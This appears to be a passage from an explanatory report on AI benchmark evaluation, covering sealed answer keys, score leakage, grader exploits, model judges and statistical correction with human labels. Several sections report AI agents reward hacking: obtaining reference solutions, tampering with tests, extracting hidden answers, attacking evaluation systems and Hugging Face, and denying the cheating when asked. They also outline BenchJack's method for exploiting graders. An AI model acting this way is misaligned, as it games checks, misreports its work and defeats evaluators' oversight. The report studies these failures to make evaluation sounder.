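Others have found the same gap and taken steps to close it. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes moving the project's history to a hidden folder, giving the agent a fresh history with a single entry, and blocking five GitHub addresses. It warns that these fixes may be incomplete. The old history is still on the machine under an obscure name, and copies of the code may exist on websites outside the blocked list. Epoch AI goes further for SWE-bench Verified, deleting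 all history after the date of the bug report and allowing no network access. Some agents may also try to manipulate the scorer, which is a different problem from looking for answers.

### When the scores give the answers away

A scoring service that never shows its answers still reveals something about them with every score. Suppose a private test has 100 yes-or-no questions. A team answers "yes" to all of them and scores 55. It then changes only the first answer to "no". If the score rises to 56, the right answer is "no", and if it falls to 54, the right answer is "yes". The team can learn the whole answer key by repeating this for each of the other questions.

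Few teams would be so blatant, and the trick doesn't work as neatly when each answer is a whole grid of coloured squares. But a team can get an inflated score without meaning to. Imagine 100 versions of a system, each of which would solve half of all puzzles of a certain kind. On a particular set of 120 puzzles, chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points:

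√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 0.046

If their errors are independent, the best of 100 such scores will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A team that submits all 100 versions and reports the best will therefore report about 61% for a system that really solves 50%. That version should score about 50% on fresh puzzles.

To guard against this, ARC Prize tells model providers not to expect repeated rounds of testing and improvement. In its 2025 competition, it used the semi-private puzzles for the public standings but decided the winners on the private set at the end, so a team would gain nothing by fitting its system to the standings. Teams also had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores.

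### A perfect seal on a wrong answer

At best, sealing an answer key shows that nobody changed it or saw it too early, but not that the key is correct. Suppose the invoicing team miscounts and seals the answer 4 when the correct answer is 3. It publishes the hash, keeps the file secret and opens it on the promised day. The file matches the hash, but every system that answered 3 is marked wrong.

Secrecy can even help errors survive, because fewer people check for them. Many errors remained in FrontierMath's mostly private problems until Epoch AI later reviewed them. In the second batch of First Proof, one outside expert checked each human solution before the test, and the organisers used the comments to revise some solutions. That must have removed some mistakes, but a single referee reads a proof far less critically than a whole field does once it is public.

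Outsiders can't inspect a hidden answer key and have to take the evaluator's word about who has seen it. A key hidden from the public can still be available to the developer of a tested system. Abouzaid and colleagues point out, for example, that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions.

First Proof avoids much of this by making everything public after each batch. Its *Third Batch* (2026) page links to the human solutions, the AI systems' solutions, the referees' reports and the logs, so anyone with the expertise can dispute a verdict. But each problem works only once as a sealed test, and the organisers estimate that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few suitable problems a year.

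Using new problems each time also makes progress hard to measure. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a program that combines several companies' models, solved nine of the ten problems in the third batch, and that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. It also reports that ProofCouncil and the underlying OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. But *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate because both the problems and the scoring changed. Those changes also make the gain of two problems hard to interpret, since the third batch may have been easier for these systems.

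People will keep using the problems after the solutions are unsealed, with weaker protection. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports running a system on the third batch after the solutions had come out. The testers kept the system offline and removed the authors' statements about the intended answers from its input. A language model then compared the system's results with the published answers but did not review the proofs. Such a run can be useful, but its score shouldn't be ranked with the referees' scores.

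An evaluator can compromise between hiding all the questions and publishing them all by releasing a random tenth each year for outsiders to check. If they find mistakes in 20% of those, the hidden questions probably have a similar error rate. The evaluator can also let a few independent experts check the hidden key under a confidentiality agreement, though each additional reader could leak it.

### Correcting a key after opening it

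Once the key is unsealed, people will find mistakes in it, and the evaluator has to decide what to do about scores that are already public. Suppose that on a 200-question test, the sealed key gives system A 120 right answers and system B 118. Readers then find ten wrong answers in the key. Correcting them takes no points from either system but adds two to A's score and seven to B's, so B now leads by 125 to 122.

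If the evaluator corrects the ten answers and regrades, B leads by 125 to 122. If it throws the ten questions out, A leads by 120 to 118. Both are defensible, and by this time the evaluator knows which system each would favour. It should therefore choose before opening the key, and it can write the choice into the sealed file along with the answers. (How people should challenge an answer, and who should decide, is a separate matter.)

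Evaluators can regrade old responses if the only error was in the recorded answer. But if the question was missing a condition, the systems answered a different question and would have to answer the repaired one. By then the answers are public, so a newer model may have trained on them, and some older models may no longer be available.

Other changes to a test cause the same problem. When Epoch AI upgraded the software and token limits for its SWE-bench Verified runs in February 2026, the same models performed significantly better. Epoch AI reran the most important models, and its chart now shows only post-upgrade results by default.

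## What happens when the tested system aims at the grader?

Sealing the answer key stops the tested system from reading it, but the grader still has to examine something the system produced. According to *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), graders of coding agents look at files the agent wrote, the results of running tests on its code, and effects it caused on a machine. Agents have already used all three to score without doing the task.

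The invoicing team's two tests, for example, have to run the patched program. If the patch and the tests run on the same machine, a patch could in principle change the test results without fixing the export.

### Why a fixed rule invites this

The formula for a benchmark score, q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, treated the false-pass rate a as a constant, which is reasonable when wrong responses are honest mistakes. But a system that searches for responses the grader will accept produces different wrong responses, so a depends on how good the search is. Suppose a system is right on 30% of tasks, and the grader rejects 20% of right responses. If the grader accepts 10% of honest mistakes, the system scores 31%. If the system finds a trick that gets 90% of its wrong responses accepted, it scores 87%. Even a careful measurement of a on honest mistakes would not have predicted the higher score.

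A system can aim at the grader without planning to. Reinforcement learning makes whatever behavior earned a high reward more likely, and a shortcut that passes the tests earns as much as a real solution. Developers call the result reward hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, points out in the *Background* to its study of cheating that models may have already learned such strategies in training before they are evaluated.

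The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. The problem isn't confined to programming. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also offers agents chances to cheat in mathematical research, office work and visual tasks.

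Many attempts to manipulate the grader fail. CAISI found that models tried to change the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the benchmark restores its test files before grading.

### What BenchJack found

Restoring the test files was not enough. In May 2026, a team at UC Berkeley presented BenchJack, a program that directs an AI coding agent to attack a benchmark's grading. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. First, the agent works out how the benchmark arrives at a score and where the grader handles material that a tested system controls. It then looks for eight kinds of flaw that the researchers had collected from past incidents. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs the benchmark in the official way to see what the exploit scores. The exploit may use only the information and actions available to a tested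 system.

BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks of programming, web browsing and other computer work. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, its exploits got nearly full marks without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, the exploit worked on fewer than 90% of the tasks.

Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The flaws that affected every task caused the damage, since just one can invalidate 500 carefully written tests. Typically the agent and the grader shared an environment, or the grader relied on output that the agent's code could alter.

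A second coding agent then tried to repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones when it attacked the repaired versions. The repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair on those four brought the share from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Wang and colleagues think patches won't be enough for benchmarks where the agent and the grader run in the same process, and that these need to be redesigned.

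A result of zero means only that BenchJack found nothing more, since how exploitable a benchmark looks depends partly on the attacker. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an earlier audit by the same team reached only 73% on OSWorld. A month later, BenchJack got a nearly perfect score there.

### How much did cheating raise real scores?

BenchJack measures what a grader would accept. Its agent was told to find exploits, while a system under test is told to do the task, so the "near 100%" result is very weak evidence of how inflated the published scores were. Someone has to read the records of real runs to find that out.

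In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI looked for cheating with the help of model reviewers. On SWE-bench Verified, they found that models had succeeded by looking up newer code in 0.1% of runs and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. BenchJack's exploit later worked on almost every task in that benchmark. The highest share of cheating they found was 4.8%, on a private cybersecurity benchmark. All these figures are lower bounds. The models tested included o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which are now old.

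Some later models cheated far more. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs for Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company. They counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut relevant to its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13%. The agents mostly obtained reference solutions, often from the project's history, rather than tampering with the grader. The models ran under different conditions, including different network access, so these rates are a poor basis for ranking them.

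Fable 5 had violations on 36 of the 49 tasks it passed (73%), but it may have been able to pass some of those 36 without cheating. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of them, with violations on at most four, and did not pass the other 12. If Fable 5.1's results are a fair guide to what Fable 5 could have done without cheating, then cheating added between 12 and 16 tasks to Fable 5's count, or about a quarter to a third of its passes.

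### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, the treatment of cheating decided the result of an evaluation. METR (2026) was measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the human working time of tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from human working time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

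METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some runs, the model extracted information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR computed the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
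| Leave them out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The last figure is about 24 times the first, although all three were calculated from the same runs. The difference is so large because the curve crosses 50% among the longest tasks, and there are few of those. Leaving out the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of these long tasks. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

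METR usually counts cheating as failure. This measures what the model did without cheating, but it may understate what the model could have done, since a model that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the work. Dropping the cheating runs probably overstates what the model can do, if models cheat most on tasks they find hard. Counting those runs as successes measures the length of tasks the model can get marked as passed, which is not what people want a time horizon to measure.

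For its overall judgement, METR fell back on other evidence. It concluded from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

Automatic scoring does not settle the result of a suspicious run in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag such runs, and then several human reviewers decide how to score them.

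It isn't obvious what those reviewers should count as cheating. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies that the task disallows. AISI's covers actions that are out of scope or against the rules. CAISI's is broader and includes exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it was built, even if the model breaks no stated rule. Under that definition, whether a model cheated depends on the evaluator's intentions, not the model's.

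The rules can be wrong. In one cybersecurity benchmark, CAISI told models not to look up any additional information about a vulnerability. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, this also banned downloading the target's source code, which human researchers often do and which CAISI considered reasonable. CAISI rewrote the rule to allow it.

People disagree even when they share a definition. Two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 passing runs as legitimate or unearned, where "unearned" included passes that happened only because the tests were too weak. They agreed on 34 runs (87%), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25 because both people used the same label for most runs. In all five disagreements, the same person gave the harsher label.

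One way around the problem is to give agents tasks that nobody can pass honestly. *Who Grades the Agent?* describes ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions, so every pass is a cheat and a machine can count the cheats. This measures how readily a model cheats, but it doesn't help METR decide what to do with a suspicious run on a task that has an honest solution.

### How each kind of grader fails

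A trick that works once against a mechanical grader will work every time, and on every task with the same flaw. That is how BenchJack could go from nothing to nearly full marks. But because the exploit is repeatable, the evaluator can also repair the flaw by replaying the exploit, changing the grader, and replaying it again to see whether the change worked.

Blocking only the known exploit is not enough, though. In three repairs that Luo and colleagues studied, closing one route could leave the protected information reachable by another. They therefore replay the old exploit, check that the reference solution still passes, have an agent make new attempts, and audit any that pass. After the final repairs, no attempt reached the protected information, but three cases are a small sample.

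A model judge has a different weakness, because the response it grades can contain text meant to influence it. Wang and colleagues treat this as one of their eight kinds of flaw, though they rate it among the less severe in the benchmarks they audited. It is also harder to fix with confidence. An evaluator can separate the response from the judge's instructions more clearly and test the judge on known tricks, but can't set in code how much a persuasive sentence will influence the judge. A trick that failed once may succeed when it is reworded or run again.

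A model judge can read the record of what an agent did, which a test of the finished code doesn't cover. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving each record to three model reviewers and combining their scores. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI told them the intended solution and gave them examples of what to flag. AISI uses a similar monitor and warns that it may miss cases.

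A person reading a record may notice a trick that nobody had listed. But there is far too much to read, and cheating can be rare. If a model cheats successfully in 0.2% of runs, someone who reads 100 random runs has an 82% chance of seeing no cheating. In one case last summer, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had over a thousand very long records to examine. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

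People can also be misled, as the studies of confident but wrong answers suggested. Asking the model what it did is little help. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, so a reviewer has to rely on the actions in the record.

Checking also takes time. In theory, METR's thousand or so runs need about a day of computing, but the whole process, including the review, typically takes at least one to two weeks.

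### Is it enough to keep the system away from the grader?

A natural objection is that all this tampering comes from careless engineering, because a tested system can't alter a grader it can't reach.

The evidence supports much of this. In the BenchJack study, the benchmarks that stayed repaired had strong isolation and a fixed format for results. Repairs did not last on benchmarks where the agent and the grader ran together. The invoicing team could run the patched program on one machine, copy only the exported file to another, and count the rows there, so that nothing in the patch could change how the rows were counted. If the team also tested with customer lists the AI system had never seen, the system couldn't pass by fitting the patch to particular test cases.

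An automated evaluation needs more than one safeguard against tampering. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), which studies agents that build machine-learning systems, finds that the evaluation code and the test data need separate protections, and that a scripted attacker could easily exploit whichever one the evaluator had neglected.

Barriers may also lead evaluators to underestimate what agents can do in ordinary work. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline, but agents had used the internet mostly to install software, and sometimes to read documentation.

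A capable agent may attack the barrier between it and the grader. AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible because of a configuration error, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. It failed because AISI had secured them well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

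Separating the grader from the tested system does not fix a grading rule that checks for the wrong thing. On CAISI's private cybersecurity benchmark, models were supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability, but the grader checked only for the effect the exploit would have on a server. Some models produced that effect by cruder means. They did not tamper with the grader, and it correctly recorded what had happened to the server, so isolating it would not have prevented any of those passes.

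## Where is human judgement still needed, and how much of it?

Someone who read only a few of those passing runs could have noticed that the models never exploited the intended vulnerability. People can do several kinds of work on an automated evaluation without grading the runs.

| What people do | Errors they can catch | Errors they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Write the criteria | A missing requirement, if somebody thinks of it | A grader that misapplies the criteria |
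| Label a random sample of responses | Any common error, including kinds that nobody foresaw | Rare errors, and wrong verdicts outside the sample |
| Rule on challenges to verdicts | A wrong verdict that somebody notices and wants changed | Errors that nobody has a reason to report |
| Audit the grader with known cases | A fault that affects many tasks | Faults that the auditor didn't think to test for |

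The patch that drops three customers from the invoicing export shows the differences. The maintainer could have prevented the false pass by requiring a row count in advance, but she only thought of that when she saw the file. She could have found the fault by labelling a random sample that included the patch. An auditor could have deliberately written a patch that deletes customers and checked whether the tests accepted it. A challenge is the least likely to help, because the developer whose system wrote the patch has little reason to dispute a pass.

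Challenges to grades correct false fails more often than false passes, so an evaluator who relies on them alone will inflate scores. Publishing the responses helps because rivals, who have a motive to dispute a pass, can then see the evidence they need to do so.

Only the random sample shows how far off the overall score is, although it is poor at finding rare faults.

### Correcting a score with a labelled sample

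An evaluator who knows the false-pass rate a and the false-fail rate b can solve the score formula, q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, for the true rate:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. The two error rates come from a sample that people have labelled.

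Suppose a model judge has graded 5,000 patches from one AI system and passed 70% of them. The judge then grades another 200 patches, drawn at random from the same source, and maintainers grade the same 200 without seeing its verdicts.

| | Maintainers pass | Maintainers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 118 | 22 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 50 |

The judge accepted 22 of the 72 bad patches, so its false-acceptance rate, a, is about 0.306. It rejected 10 of the 128 good ones, so its false-rejection rate, b, is about 0.078. The corrected rate is (0.70 − 0.306) / (1 − 0.306 − 0.078), or 64%.

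Measuring a and b once and reusing them for every later system can give badly wrong results. The previous section described a system that was right on 30% of tasks but scored 87% by tricking a grader whose error rates on honest work were a = 0.10 and b = 0.20. With those rates, the formula estimates the true rate at 110%, which is obviously impossible. If the trick had worked on only half of the wrong responses, the system would have scored 59%, and the formula would have given 70%, which is believable but far too high.

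*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) raises the related problem that a judge may be more accurate on some parts of an evaluation than on others. Error rates measured mostly on easy tasks won't suit a test with more hard ones. The paper's method can use separate error rates for different kinds of output.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to use the same labels skips the error rates. Take the judge's average on the 5,000 patches, then add the average difference between the maintainers' verdicts and the judge's on the 200. The maintainers alone passed 5% of the sample and the judge alone passed 11%, so the estimate is

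0.70 + (0.05 − 0.11) = 0.64

This method is called prediction-powered inference. Its estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are correct. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise.

The estimate's variance has two parts. One is the chance variation in the judge's average over 5,000 patches, and the other is the variation in the difference over 200:

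(0.70 × 0.30) / 5,000 + (0.16 − 0.06²) / 200 ≈ 0.00082

The 0.16 is the share of patches on which the judge and the maintainers disagreed. The square root of the total gives a standard error of about 0.029. The 200 human labels alone would also have given an estimate of 64%, but with a standard error of 0.034. Reaching 0.029 with human labels alone would take about 280 of them, so the judge's 5,000 verdicts reduce the standard error as much as about 80 extra human labels would.

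Blending the corrected estimate with the plain human average makes better use of the judge's verdicts. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the human ones. Here the corrected estimate gets a weight of 0.65, the standard error falls to 0.026, and the judge's verdicts are worth about 130 extra human labels. A million more verdicts from the same judge would raise that figure only to about 140, because the 200 human labels would still be the only evidence about the judge's bias.

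The labels in the sample have to come from people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test suite of 54 code directories. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model. A correction based on such labels would leave in place any error that the judge and the labelling model share.

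The sample also has to be random. If the maintainers look only at patches where the verdict seems odd, they will find far more mistakes per patch than the judge makes overall. They should fix those verdicts, but they can't use them to correct the average.

### How much can a judge save?

In the example, the judge agreed with the maintainers on 84% of patches, but even a judge with high agreement may save little human work. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that the saving is small when the tested system is at least as good as the judge, which is when evaluators most want to save human work.

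Their theorem applies if the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the tested system is right. The judge's verdicts can then at most double the effective number of human labels. An evaluator with 200 human labels will never do better than one with 400 and no judge, no matter how many responses the judge grades.

The condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Take a system that is right on 90% of tasks. A judge that passed everything unread would agree with people 90% of the time, so a real judge that agrees on 88% satisfies the condition. On a sample of 200, its verdicts might look like this:

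| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 164 | 8 |
| Judge fails | 16 | 12 |

This judge was wrong about 16 of the 28 responses it failed. Its verdicts improve the estimate here by at most as much as about 50 extra human labels would, although it agrees with people more often than the judge in the invoicing example did. Without the blending step, using its verdicts would make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone.

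So a high agreement rate is weak evidence that a judge is useful. Dorner and colleagues also show that it doesn't rule out bias. A judge that agrees with people 84% of the time can score a system up to 16 points too high or too low, so two systems would have to differ by more than 32 points before that agreement rate guaranteed the right order.

The theorem assumes that verdicts are pass or fail, that the human labels are correct and come from a uniform random sample, and that the method must be right on average for any judge. The proof also treats the judge as a black box, so it does not use knowledge of which kinds of response the judge gets wrong. Comparing the judge's agreement rate with the system's score makes most sense when judging a response is about as hard as producing one.

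Relaxing some of these assumptions helps only a little. Having the judge give a probability instead of a plain pass or fail made the labels more valuable, but a judge weaker than the tested system still couldn't double their value. Sampling separately from different groups of tasks rarely more than doubled their value. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the conversation questions of MT-Bench, pass-or-fail verdicts less than doubled the labels' value, except when the leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the tested system, so it applies equally to newer judges and systems.

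A judge with an answer key can exceed the limit because the key makes judging much easier than answering. If a system is right on 80% of questions and a judge with the official answers errs on only 2% of responses, split evenly between false passes and false fails, the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the system. Under a more general version of the theorem, the limit for such a judge is 20 times the value of the labels instead of twice. With these errors, the judge multiplies their value by about eight, so 200 labels are as useful as about 1,650 without the judge.

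The answer key must be right, though. If the key is wrong on a fifth of the questions, a system that is right 90% of the time will have about 18% of its responses marked wrong when they are correct. The grader then agrees with the truth only 82% of the time, and the factor of two applies again. To detect these errors, the people who label the sample must judge whether each response is correct, not whether it matches the key.

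These results suggest roughly how much human labelling an evaluator needs. If a system is right 64% of the time, measuring its accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,300 human labels. The judge from the invoicing example reduces that to about 1,340 at best, or 112 hours at five minutes each. The evaluator needs a new sample for every system, since a judge's bias can differ from one system to the next. A standard error of three points takes a ninth as many labels and is small enough to catch a badly wrong score, but not to rank two systems with similar accuracy.

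### When the reviewer only approves

Asking the maintainers to correct the judge's verdicts could save time, but it often fails, as Dietz (2026) explains in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Reviewers who see the machine's answer before forming their own opinion are drawn towards it, and under time pressure they tend to believe it. The translation reviewers who left planted false errors in place are one example.

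Approving the judge's verdict is also easier than overturning it, because a reviewer can approve at a glance but has to find a fault before she can overturn a pass. If the judge is right on 84% of patches, a reviewer who approves every verdict without reading the patch is also right on 84%, and her record doesn't look suspicious.

Rubber-stamping is especially harmful when a human-graded sample is used to correct the judge's scores, because it makes the estimate less accurate while making it look more precise. If reviewers who see the judge's verdicts overturn only half of the ones they would otherwise have disputed, the correction shrinks from six points to three, and the estimate becomes 67% instead of 64%. The standard error falls from 0.029 to 0.021 because the reviewers and the judge seem to disagree less.

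Dietz accepts that having people grade unaided avoids this. But giving one overall score to a long response is hard, people tire and overlook details, and their criteria shift as they read. She proposes instead that people say what matters and the model looks for it. This builds on a method that the TREC search tests have used for about two decades. Assessors list "nuggets", single pieces of information that a good response should contain, and score each response by the nuggets found in it. NIST's assessors originally had to match nuggets to responses by hand, which made the method expensive.

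In the new design, the expert first reads some of the systems' responses in random order, without the systems' names. She highlights passages that matter or writes notes in her own words, and marks each point as something a response must have, should have or must avoid. In one example about the avocado trade, she highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico and notes that the popularity of avocados has led to more crime.

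A model helps with the wording only after the expert has noted her idea, turning the note into a self-contained question that she can edit. Before she commits to it, she can see which passages in the collected responses the model would count as a match. If the passage that gave her the idea isn't among them, she knows the wording is too narrow. The model then checks every response against every nugget, and the expert looks at the resulting ranking to see whether low-ranked systems really left out something useful.

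The order of these steps addresses rubber-stamping because the expert never has to approve a criterion that a model proposed. The steps also leave a record, so two people who disagree about a score can trace it to a particular nugget and the note behind it.

The tool is still a prototype, and Dietz reports no measurements of whether it leads to better verdicts. Two weaknesses seem likely. An expert who gets her ideas from the systems' own responses may miss something they all left out. She may also build her prejudices into the score if she adjusts the nuggets until the ranking matches her impression of the systems. The model can also mismatch nuggets and responses, so people would still need to check a random sample of matches.

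### A key that systems can dispute

An expert's first answer is sometimes too unreliable to serve as the answer key. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied "deep research reports", long AI-written documents that combine many sources. The task was to decide whether the scientific literature supports a given sentence in a report, which can take hours.

Researchers recruited experts with PhD-level training and gave them reports in fields where each had published peer-reviewed work. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. For most of these, the researchers had taken a real sentence and inserted an error, such as a reversed cause or a conclusion broader than the evidence. Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

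The researchers then let AI fact-checkers challenge the experts' answers. A fact-checker that disagreed with an answer had to submit its own verdict with evidence and a written argument. An expert compared this with the recorded reasons for the existing answer and changed the answer only if the challenger's case was stronger. The researchers scored the fact-checker against the revised answers. Three increasingly capable fact-checkers took turns as challenger.

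| Round | Claims that needed an expert | Share of all expert time | Accuracy on the hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First challenger | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second challenger | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third challenger | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article about the same work, suggests that the experts did so much better because someone settling a dispute can concentrate on comparing two arguments, instead of having to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict from scratch.

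The experts were selective about when they deferred to the fact-checker. In a breakdown that matches the first round's totals, they changed their minds in 80% of the cases where they had been wrong and the fact-checker right, but in only 17% of the cases where they had been right and the fact-checker wrong. They had worked out their own answers before seeing the fact-checker's, the order Dietz recommends, and the fact-checker's answers had to include reasons.

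But in 11% of cases the expert and the fact-checker were both wrong, and none of those cases improved. A challenge procedure depends on disagreement, so it won't correct a mistake both of them make until a better challenger disputes it.

Of the 143 hidden claims in the test set, 120 contained inserted errors, so a person who rejected every claim would have scored about 84%. The experts' accuracy of 60.8% shows that they accepted many false claims. Some of their later improvement may have come from rejecting claims more readily, and some from looking at the same claims again.

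Most of the experts' work was in the first round, which any expert-made key would have needed. When the process was replayed with experts settling only half of the disputes, accuracy after the last round was 85.3%. With three-quarters settled, it was 89.5%. An evaluator with little expert time can therefore leave some disputes for later without losing much accuracy.

Challenges change the key after systems have responded, so the evaluator has to regrade every system with the revised key. Huang and colleagues tie each score to a numbered version of the key. They expect repeated changes to shift the key towards the challengers' habits. They plan to leave most future rulings to AI auditors and to have experts recheck the key once more than 5% of its verdicts have changed.

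### Tasks that nobody available can grade

Some tasks may have no expert who can label even a sample. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) proposes a way to test a judge without labels. For each item, the judge must produce a similar item that deserves the same label for the same reasons. A checking procedure then randomly chooses whether to compare how the parts of the two items meet the criteria or to compare the overall result. Under the proof's assumptions, a judge that can't determine the correct labels has a 25% chance of passing one round and about a 1.6% chance of passing three.

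The guarantee applies to pass-or-fail labels, and only relative to the written rubric. A judge could pass every round using a rubric that omits lost customers, and the test would show only that the judge can apply a flawed rubric.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a "critique-resilient" benchmark, which counts an answer as correct if no critic has produced a specific objection that survives checking. This works for tasks where somebody can point to an error in a wrong answer and check it without understanding the whole answer. A mathematician who can't verify a fifty-page proof may still be able to check that one number contradicts a lemma on page 12. Similarly, anyone can confirm that a customer is missing by searching the exported file for her address, without reading any code.

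The AI models write the questions as well as the answers:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. If any other model finds a real error in that answer, or shows that the question is badly posed, the question is dropped.
2. Another model answers the question.
3. The model that wrote the question either accepts the answer or makes a specific objection. It can object that the answer is wrong, or that it leaves out too much for anyone to check.
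4. The two models may argue about the objection for up to five turns each.
5. A panel of other models votes on the objection. If the vote isn't unanimous, a person decides.

The person rules only on the objection, for instance whether a counterexample really refutes a claim. She doesn't have to certify the whole answer.

Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. The question-writers objected to 618 of about 1,800 answers, and only 44 of those disputes reached a person. People also settled 17 disputes about the questions and the question-writers' own answers. Including preliminary experiments, they ruled on 186 claims in about 90 hours. The resulting ranking of the models was similar to their rankings on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 means the same order.

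That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and almost any sensible test would rank GPT-5.2 above GPT-3.5. The four strongest models formed a single cluster at the top. Marro and colleagues also found that the ranking hardly changed when weak models replaced the human adjudicators, but people had decided so few of the disputes that different rulings could not have changed it much.

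The bigger worry is wrong answers that no critic objects to. Marro and colleagues looked for them by comparing pairs of surviving answers to the same question. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, judged that 4.2% of the pairs contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The share was between 14% and 19% for pairs with an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs of answers from the strongest models.

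The low figure for the strongest models could mean that nearly all their surviving answers are right, or that the models make the same mistakes, so their wrong answers agree and this check can't find them. Critics could have the same circularity problem as model judges. Marro and colleagues claim only that a surviving answer has withstood the best objections so far, not that it is correct. They suggest running stronger critics on the same questions later.

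An evaluator could reduce the risk by having people check a random sample of the answers that drew no objection. But on tasks beyond human understanding, those people would face the same difficulty as the critics and might need weeks for each answer. The experiment didn't test this, because its adjudicators had degrees in mathematics or computer science and could follow the disputes they ruled on.

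Outside mathematics and programming, a bad answer may contain no single error that a critic can point to. *EuroExec* (2026) tests language models on decisions that European executives face, where a recommendation can be poor even though every sentence in it is defensible. Human experts graded the answers, and the paper describes them as the best judges of such open-ended work. It also warns that testing newer models will become harder each year, as the organisation loses access to the experts who graded the earlier ones.
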